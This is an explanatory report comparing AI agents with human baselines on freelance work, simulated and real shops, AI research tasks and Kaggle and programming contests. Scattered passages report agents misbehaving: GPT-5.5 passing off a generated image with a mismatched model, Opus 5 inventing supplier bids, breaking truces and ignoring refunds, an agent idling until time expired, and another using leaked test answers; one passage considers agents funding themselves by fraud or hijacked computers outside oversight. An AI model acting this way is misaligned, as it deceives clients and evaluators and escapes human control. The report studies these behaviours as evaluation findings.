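| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

These figures suggest that the agents were near breaking even, but they don't show whether any of them would make a profit. The center set the caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so actual costs were probably lower. Income would also be lower if, as at launch, the agents mostly completed the cheaper projects. An agent that could choose its work would do much better. If all of Fable 5's successes were in one third of the projects and it attempted only those, it would succeed 47% of the time at the same cost per attempt.

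### What a market price measures

A job's market price shows how much an agent could earn from it, but is a poor measure of difficulty because it also depends on where freelancers live and how many of them want the work. The average project in the index paid about $22 an hour, but the freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour. They may have sold the researchers their better-paid projects, or some of the reported prices may have been too high.

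The prices also come only from finished work. They leave out rejected work and the unpaid hours freelancers spend looking for clients, much as METR's completion times leave out failed attempts.

How long these projects take people doesn't predict whether agents will succeed at them either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so it couldn't calculate a useful time horizon. An agent might be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons from software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent could earn money from other work.

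### When failed work drives clients away

The break-even rule assumes that a failed job costs the agent nothing except computing. In practice, an unhappy client may leave a bad review. If each failure loses the agent an amount L in future income, its average profit becomes

profit = p × F − c − (1 − p) × L

and it breaks even when p = (c + L)/(F + L). The table uses the same invented fee of $200 and computing cost of $20.

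| Success rate | Profit per attempt if failures do no further damage | If each failure loses $50 of future income | If each failure loses $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $10 | −$33 | −$160 |
| 30% | $40 | $5 | −$100 |
| 60% | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| 90% | $160 | $155 | $140 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 10% | 28% | 55% |

Early bad luck can also ruin an agent that would make money on average. With $100 to start, it can pay for five attempts. At a 15% success rate, there is a 44% chance that all five will fail and leave it with nothing.

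An agent could protect its reputation by withholding bad work. In the 30% row, perfect self-checking would turn an average loss of $100 into a profit of $40, if clients didn't mind receiving nothing. But current agents may not be good enough at checking their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom, and submitted it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. A client might pay for work like this and discover the problem later.

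### Simulated businesses

Running a business also requires an agent to stay solvent for months. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this with a simulated vending machine, partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is its final cash plus the value of its unsold goods. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how many items customers buy at each price.

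The human baseline was measured on one person, who used the same tools for five hours without knowing the task beforehand and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, though its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. These totals cover different lengths of time, since the person got through 67 simulated days and was still selling at the end, while Sonnet's runs averaged about 124 days. Sonnet still gained more per day, about $14 to the person's $5, but one beginner's first attempt is very weak evidence of how well people can do.

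The agents' failures are more informative. Agents often assumed a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way, then failed to recover. In one run, Sonnet decided to close the business, discovered the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. An agent that responded this way to an ordinary delay could lose its server even if it was profitable.

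The score also leaves out the cost of computing. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), which would cost $75 at a hypothetical price of $3 per million. Sonnet's average gain would easily cover this, but only if real customers bought as readily as the simulated ones.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that year. The best model beat the human baseline on the first version, but even top models make only a small fraction of the human estimate on the second. Much of this reversal may come from replacing a beginner's measured result with an estimate of what a skilled person could achieve.

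In the latest published test, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, the highest of three models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is about 18% of the human estimate, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the three models were running rival vending machines on the same street.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces with its competitors and ignored refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. Its better behavior may have lowered its score, though the models also differ in other ways. The final balance therefore reflects both business skill and willingness to cheat, and cheating in a simulation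 doesn't lead to lawsuits. *AutoVend* (2026) similarly notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It also lists newer benchmarks that simulate online stores and a supermarket.

### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic says the agent did worse than "what would be expected of a human manager", but this is an informal judgment that isn't based on a measured human attempt or a market price.

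Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The improvement wasn't entirely due to the agent, because its customers, mostly Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

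The agent also depended on people. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to make its purchases, and people had to intervene when customers misled it. When staff were voting on a name for a second AI agent that would manage the shop, the shopkeeping agent believed one employee's unsupported claim about the votes. It then announced that another employee, who had only suggested a name, had been elected chief executive of the business. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage. They gave an agent $1,000 to start a shop in their newsroom, and according to Futurism, it went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

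Human help of this kind makes the profits hard to interpret, because a self-supporting agent would have to pay for it. Andon Labs partly addresses this problem at its own vending machines by charging the agents for restocking and other help. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The company has since opened an AI-run shop with a three-year lease and human employees, according to Latent Space, a technology podcast. Rent and wages make the shop a harder test of whether an agent can cover its costs.

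### From income to computing power

Even a profitable agent needs steady work to keep a server. Suppose a server costs $48 a day and each job takes four hours. An agent that works all day can do six jobs, so computing costs $8 per job. If it earns $200 for each success, it breaks even with a 4% success rate. If it finds only one job a day, that job has to cover the full $48, and the agent needs a 24% success rate.

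None of the three kinds of test shows whether an agent could find this much work. In the Remote Labor Index, agents receive the brief without having to win the client, and the researchers excluded projects that require talking to clients. The freelancers who set the prices had verified accounts and an average of 89 previous jobs. An agent with a new account might have to charge much less, if it could pass the identity check at all. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions.

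Competition would also push prices down. If other agents can do a $200 job for $20 of computing, clients will soon stop paying $200. At a fee of $40, an agent with the same computing cost would need a 50% success rate to break even, instead of 10%. Copies of a successful agent would lower fees further by competing with one another for the same jobs.

If a platform or bank has a 10% chance each week of detecting the agent and closing its account, more than half of such accounts will be closed within seven weeks. Each closure could freeze the agent's money and force it to pass another identity check.

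These omissions make earning money look easier than it is, but testing only lawful work could make it look harder. An agent may be able to get money through fraud or theft without doing work that a client would accept, and it can avoid paying for computing by taking over other people's computers. An agent that can't earn enough from freelance work might therefore still be able to support itself. Anthropic warns that criminals could use an agent's business skills to finance their activities, and that more autonomous AI systems may eventually have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

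## How are AI agents compared with human researchers on AI research?

Many tests of AI research have no set endpoint because a model, unlike a fixed bug, can usually be improved further. Testers give people and agents the same problem and budget, then compare how much progress each makes.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of this kind. Its seven environments are machine learning problems, such as making a calculation run faster on a graphics processor or repairing a language model with a scrambled component. METR designed them so that most human experts could make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In each environment, a weak starting solution scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and any solution better than the reference scores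 above 1.

Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above 0 in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. Whether they did better than the best AI agents depended on how much time both had.

| Total time per environment | Best agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Four times the human score |
| 8 hours | Slightly below the human score |
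| 32 hours | Half the human score |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. A person two hours into an unfamiliar problem may still be reading the code, which earns no points. Ratios can also exaggerate a gap between low scores, since 0.2 is four times 0.05. With more time, people's scores rose faster than the agents' did. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best one counted. For people this meant four eight-hour attempts, so the result doesn't show what one expert could do in four days.

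In RE-Bench, AI agents outscored human experts with a two-hour budget but scored lower than them with a 32-hour budget. The lead changed somewhere between two and eight hours. Because a result from a single time budget can mislead, researchers need to plot both scores against the budget and report where the lines cross.

The crossing point also depends on whether the budget is measured in time or money. An expert's hour costs far more than an agent's, so equal spending would have favored the agents more than equal time did. METR's expenditure horizon measures such a crossing point in dollars. But when METR included RE-Bench in its time-horizon suite, it had to count each attempt as a success or a failure, which hides how scores change with the budget.

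### Separating research ideas from coding

An agent can do well on RE-Bench because it has good ideas about what to try or because it writes code quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure only the quality of an agent's ideas in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance, so it covers only experiment design and interpretation, which they call experimental taste.

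In each attempt, the Researcher, which is the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a person or a model. Another AI model checks each experiment description before the Coder sees it, and another checks each report before the Researcher reads it.

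The eight tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool contains spam, cookie notices and machine translations as well as good writing, and has about a hundred times as much Mandarin as Zulu. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, averaged over the nine languages. The Researcher can see the score on one set of texts (the validation set), but the final result comes from another (the test set).

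A Researcher has up to 120 hours of elapsed time and 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor commonly used for AI. The 40 hours include only time when the processor is working, so time spent thinking between experiments counts only towards the 120-hour limit. This removes much of the advantage that agents gained on RE-Bench by working quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The experts used the same Coder under the same limits, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

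### The compute multiplier

The main result is a ratio that Jaffe and Sherburn call the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose the expert's final score after 40 hours is 1, and the model passes that score after 20 hours. The compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model goes on to score 1.5 by the end, its compute multiplier is still 2, but its "performance multiplier", the ratio of the final scores, is 1.5.

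When the model does worse, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1 had a compute multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert needed about 7% of the budget, or three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and took the geometric mean of the ratios. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is roughly equivalent to matching the expert's final score in 17 hours, with an interval from 9 to 35. Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes parity with the experts.

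A direct comparison with an expert doesn't measure any progress a model makes after passing the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into a multiplier against the expert. If a new model needs half as much computing as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.2, the new model's multiplier is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. They calculated the figure for Opus 5.5 this way, so it also depends on how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

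A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that AI research as a whole would go 2.3 times as fast. The tasks use one processor and run one experiment at a time, whereas AI companies run many large experiments at once. METR examined the acceleration of a whole company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

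### Doubling in 3 months or in 14.6

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the final scores from the same runs show no clear acceleration, with the performance multiplier doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8).

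Diminishing returns could explain much of this difference. The table shows an invented expert whose score rises quickly at first and then levels off. It also shows the compute multiplier of a model that uses its full 40 hours to reach the same score.

| Expert's computing time | Expert's score | Multiplier of a model that finishes at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 hours | 0.80 | 0.25 |
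| 20 hours | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1 |

The multiplier doubles with each row, but the model's final score has to rise by 60% for the first doubling, 19% for the second and only 5% for the third. So if models' final scores improve at a steady rate, their compute multipliers will grow faster and faster as the models approach the expert's level. Jaffe and Sherburn's results fit this explanation, because the two measures doubled at nearly the same rate until the best models got close to the experts.

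The acceleration could still matter in practice. If the last 5% of a score takes 20 more hours of computing, a researcher who gets there in half the time saves a laboratory a lot. But the 14.6-month figure is the better measure of how much results have improved. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different budget, Coder, set of tasks or level of expert skill could change both a model's multiplier and the doubling time.

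### How much can two or three experts per task support?

If each of the 24 experts attempted only one of the eight tasks, each task had three attempts on average. The best of three attempts is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt, but not a very reliable one. The table shows where the best attempt would rank among similar researchers if Jaffe and Sherburn had picked their experts from that group at random.

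| Experts per task | Average percentile of the best attempt | Chance that even the best is below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 25% |
| 3 | 75th | 12.5% |
| 10 | 91st | 0.1% |

With three experts on every task, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one of the eight baselines came from someone below the median. A weak baseline makes a model look unusually good on that task. The confidence interval partly accounts for this, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks, as METR does for time horizons. But the interval can't show how much higher the standard would be with more experts. If another expert were twice as efficient as the current best on every task, Opus 5.5's multiplier would fall from 2.30 to about 1.15 and the interval to about 0.6 to 2.2, so the result would no longer show that the model was better.

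Other features of the comparison favor the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task with the average of six attempts by the model. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in wages, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. A laboratory could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

The experiment supports the claim that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as good researchers on these tasks, at far lower cost. It doesn't show that the model is better than the leading specialist on any of them. A model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any single model's result.

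### What people still did better

In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom stopped an experiment partway through because an idea was failing.

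Newer models make better use of long stretches of time. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often produced one working solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. Similarly, agents on RE-Bench gained less than people from extra time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 submissions by 18 models. Many submissions followed existing recipes or combined known methods, and some substantially changed a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. About 20% of the experts' submissions followed existing recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed one. The absence of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish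 models from people here, and 40 hours on one processor may be too little for either to invent much.

Separating the roles might also have held the models back by hiding the code from them. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### METR's judgment tasks

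TasteVal does not test choosing what to work on or deciding what would count as a good result. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks closer to this kind of work. Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

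The first result is striking because designing evaluations is part of AI research, and METR's staff know what they need. The weight it deserves depends on how many designs they read. A model whose designs were useful a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing no useful designs in ten attempts, but practically no chance of producing none in a hundred.

The result is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Experienced researchers discard many of their own ideas, so a failure rate of 100% would mean less if METR's staff also rejected 90% of their colleagues' first proposals. The philosophy task does include a comparison with people, but grading an argument is a different skill from finding a promising experiment, and a model could be good at only one of them.

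When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent growth rate they measured for research taste into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as quickly as the parts they did. METR's results are a reason to doubt that assumption, though low ability at one date doesn't show how fast the ability is growing.

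### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents something much closer to a complete research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation and contrast it with tests such as RE-Bench, MLE-bench and the NanoGPT speedrun, in which a program checks results against a fixed measure.

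The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further computing credits, and open web access. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors gave the papers somewhat higher marks for originality (3 and 2 out of 4), but criticised the choice of data and experiments and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

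The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings, although such small studies were weak evidence against the ideas. On TasteVal, Fable 5.1 made a related mistake by not checking whether an improvement was larger than chance variation.

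Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from AI tools. Over dozens of rounds, the tools found many of the faults that the team later criticised, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different scaffolding, nearly all the same problems appeared.

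Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are not borderline, and the AI reviewers, which had no method of their own to defend, found similar faults. Bias or bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain both rejections.

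### Did the agents have enough time?

The original authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. No human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days, so the rejections show that the agents fell short of the standard for publication, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time.

Lack of time probably wasn't the main problem, however, because both runs ended with hours left. The agents also left more than half of their model credits unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use their remaining budget.

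Some of this may be a habit of particular models. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. When given the longest period for each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs across all lengths. But an agent can finish on time without working throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that could be classified, it appeared to finish the task and then sleep until the time was up.

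Agents that stop early complicate any comparison at long budgets. If an agent's score stops rising after eight hours, the agent may have failed to find further improvements, or it may have stopped working. A tester who records only the budget offered would treat both as poor returns to extra time. To tell them apart, testers also need to record how much time and computing the agent used. They could then try telling an agent that stops early to continue.

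### Fast feedback and easy checking

Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as the best experts on TasteVal but failed badly on the two research questions. The contrast is large even though its TasteVal multiplier of 0.84 has a wide interval (0.45 to 1.78). Newer models can't explain the contrast, because both studies tested Opus 4.8. Weak coding can't explain it either, because the agents completed the engineering in both studies. Much of the difference must come from the tasks themselves.

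Checking a result is much easier on TasteVal. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, with little random error, and the score measures exactly what the Researcher is trying to improve. A model can try changes and keep the ones that raise the score, even without an explanation for why they work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether they had enough of it. For METR's evaluation designs, the people who would use them judged how useful they were.

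Training may widen this gap. AI companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results. As Newsroom America explains, this has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Models have therefore had much more practice at the kind of problem in TasteVal.

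The speed of feedback also matters. Suppose an agent needs one minute to choose its next experiment and a person needs an hour. If each experiment takes ten minutes, the agent can complete more than six times as many as the person. If each takes a week, the two complete almost the same number, and the quality of each choice matters far more than its speed. This could help explain why agents led on RE-Bench when time was short. It explains less of Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal, where thinking time doesn't use up the computing budget.

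To test the effect of easy checking directly, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation scores and the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own test sets to make up for the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

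Performance fell by about half for both models, as the explanation would predict, but with only four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. Because the two falls were similar, the experiment gives no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. These versions of the tasks were still much easier to check than open-ended research, because they had a clear measure of success and someone else had chosen the problem.

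The experts in the baseline could always see their validation scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much efficiency people would lose without them. If people's efficiency also fell by half, Opus 5.0 would be about level with them again. If it fell much less, the models' success on TasteVal would depend heavily on having a score to follow, and would be poor evidence about research without one.

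## Can competition leaderboards and contest ratings serve as human baselines?

Each expert attempt in TasteVal cost about $9,000, so Jaffe and Sherburn could afford only a few per task. Public competitions offer a human comparison for free. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, hundreds or thousands of teams have often worked on the same problem, many of them for prize money, and the site keeps their scores. Programming contests keep similar records and rate regular entrants on a single scale. Researchers can give an old problem to an AI agent and see where it would have ranked.

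Contest organisers weren't trying to measure AI, so researchers who use these scores didn't get to choose the contestants, time their work or control their tools, whereas METR did for HCAST.

### How MLE-bench uses Kaggle

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions and excluded those run by the Kaggle community, which left 586. Engineers screened these by hand and kept 75 that were relevant to modern machine learning and that they could grade themselves. The tasks include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and detecting ink on ancient scrolls.

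The team estimated how long an experienced engineer would now need to produce a sensible solution for each competition, excluding the time taken to train models. It estimated under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. A sensible solution may be far from a medal-winning one.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues built new test sets, usually by setting aside 10% of the public training data. They checked that an example submission scored about the same on the old and new tests.

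The agent receives the competition's description, the remaining data and a machine with one graphics processor. It has 24 hours to train a model and submit the model's predictions. In that time it can check that its submission file is valid but can't see its score. A program then grades the file and compares the score with Kaggle's final leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part at the time.

### What it takes to win a medal

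Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the cut-offs depend on the number of teams. In a competition with 1,000 teams, gold goes to the top 12 (ten plus 0.2% of the number of teams), silver to the rest of the top 5% (places 13 to 50), and bronze to the rest of the top 10% (places 51 to 100). *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists cut-offs from real competitions that fit this rule, with gold ending at place 12 of 1,152 teams and place 16 of 3,330.

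| Teams | Last gold place | Last silver place | Last bronze place | Share of teams with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 50 | 100 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 250 | 500 | 10% |

Kaggle varies its medal cut-offs so that a medal reflects a similar achievement in competitions of different sizes, but a bronze can still mean finishing in the top 40% of a small field or the top 10% of a large one. MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, so it gives both results equal weight.

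Medals can also depend on tiny differences in score. In a competition to identify cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a submission that scores 0.99996 would beat almost 88% of the field but win no medal. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%) but ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average. The paper therefore uses average percentile as its main measure. This is better for comparing agents because it also reflects progress on competitions where no agent wins a medal.

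### From 17% to 76%

The best agent in the original study combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, scaffolding made for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported medal rates of 70.7% with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours. Its agent won 57 medals in the 48-hour run, 19 of them gold. Each rate comes from a single run, so the results don't show how much it would vary by chance.

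| System | Main model | Hours | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 76.0% |

The leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository has a higher entry, at 77.8%, but the agent's developers acknowledge that it used leaked test answers.

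Medal rates depend heavily on scaffolding. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, with different scaffolding on the 22 easiest competitions. It won medals in 45% of attempts with AIDE and in 82% with the team's own system. GPT-5.5 won medals in 68% with OpenAI's general coding agent. A model's medal rate under ordinary scaffolding can therefore be far lower than it would be with better elicitation.

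These totals are hard to compare with human careers, even though o1-preview averaged seven golds and the title of Kaggle Grandmaster requires only five. Only nine people had won more than 75 Kaggle medals when Chan and colleagues checked, but people collect medals over years, in competitions they choose, while the agent spends one day on each of 75 competitions that someone else chose. Chan and colleagues add that some of the original competitions awarded no medals, and that agents often have newer technology than the original entrants had.

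### How contest ratings work

A rating combines results from many contests. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Without draws, A would win ten games for every one lost. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points and one who did worse loses them. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 2,000 means nothing without knowing who else is in the pool.

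Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests, uses a system of this type. It treats a contest as a set of games in which each entrant beats everyone who finishes lower. To estimate a model's rating, researchers can give it the problems from past contests, test its programs, and work out what place its score would have earned. They then look for the rating r at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place:

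expected place = 1 + the sum over all human entrants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here r_i is the rating of entrant i, and each term is the chance that this entrant beats the model. Suppose a contest has 600 entrants rated 1,200, 300 rated 1,600 and 100 rated 2,000.

| Model's rating | Expected place |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 296th |
| 2,000 | 84th |
| 2,400 | 14th |
| 2,800 | 2nd |

A model that would have finished 84th gets a rating of 2,000. Near the top, a difference of a few places changes the rating by hundreds of points, so researchers need many contests for a stable estimate. If the model always finishes first, the formula gives no finite rating, much as METR's curve has no upper limit for an agent that succeeds at everything.

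Researchers also have to decide how to count the model's time and attempts. On Codeforces, a problem is worth fewer points the later someone solves it, and wrong submissions lower the score. A model that writes a thousand programs in parallel and submits the most promising one could look fast and accurate, although it made far more attempts than any person could.

OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of about 2,700 for o3, a level that very few people reach. METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at only about two hours. Contest problems are short and exactly specified, and a program can check the answers, so a rating among the best human contestants is weak evidence of how long a software project the model can handle.

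### Taking part in live contests

AI systems can also compete in contests live. In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. AtCoder is a Japanese programming contest site. The problems in its heuristic contests are optimisation problems with no known perfect answer, so entrants can keep improving their scores until time runs out. The model competed for ten hours against twelve human finalists and came second, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak.

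Two months later, AI systems attempted the problems from the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, and were ranked separately from the students. OpenAI reported that its system solved all twelve within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved eleven, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

Entering an AI system in a live contest avoids several weaknesses of retrospective comparison. Nobody has published solutions to the new problems, people and AI systems have the same time limit, and researchers can't adjust the scoring after seeing the results. But a live contest yields only one result. Second place among thirteen entrants on a single optimisation problem doesn't show how the model would do on the next one, and nobody can rerun the contest with the same people.

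Even when humans and AI systems get the same amount of time in a live contest, their resources can differ. An ICPC team has three students who share one computer, while an AI company can run many copies of a model at once. Companies also choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise. Retrospective tests such as MLE-bench cover many more problems than live contests, and anyone can repeat them. Live contests are therefore most useful for checking whether models that score well on retrospective tests also do well on new problems.

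A score of twelve out of twelve also leaves no room to measure further improvement. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) argues more generally that comparing models with people helps researchers predict performance on new tasks, but that many of these comparisons stop being useful once models are very good.

### Who entered, and how hard did they try?

A Kaggle leaderboard doesn't show how many hours each team worked. Chan and colleagues note that people often have weeks or months for a competition, but some teams may have submitted only one quick attempt. If 500 of 1,000 teams barely tried, the team in 100th place is in the top 10% of all entrants but only the top 20% of serious ones. That team might have worked for 20 hours or for 500. A medal therefore can't be converted into the human working time that METR needs to calculate a time horizon.

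Entrants also choose their competitions. Someone who works with medical images may enter a contest on tumour detection and ignore one on taxi fares, so each leaderboard may over-represent people with relevant experience. Entrants are not a representative sample of professional engineers or the public, and the mix changes from one competition to the next.

The choice of competitions matters just as much. The company behind AIDE had reported that AIDE beat more than half of human entrants on Kaggle competitions the company selected. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of the competitions they selected.

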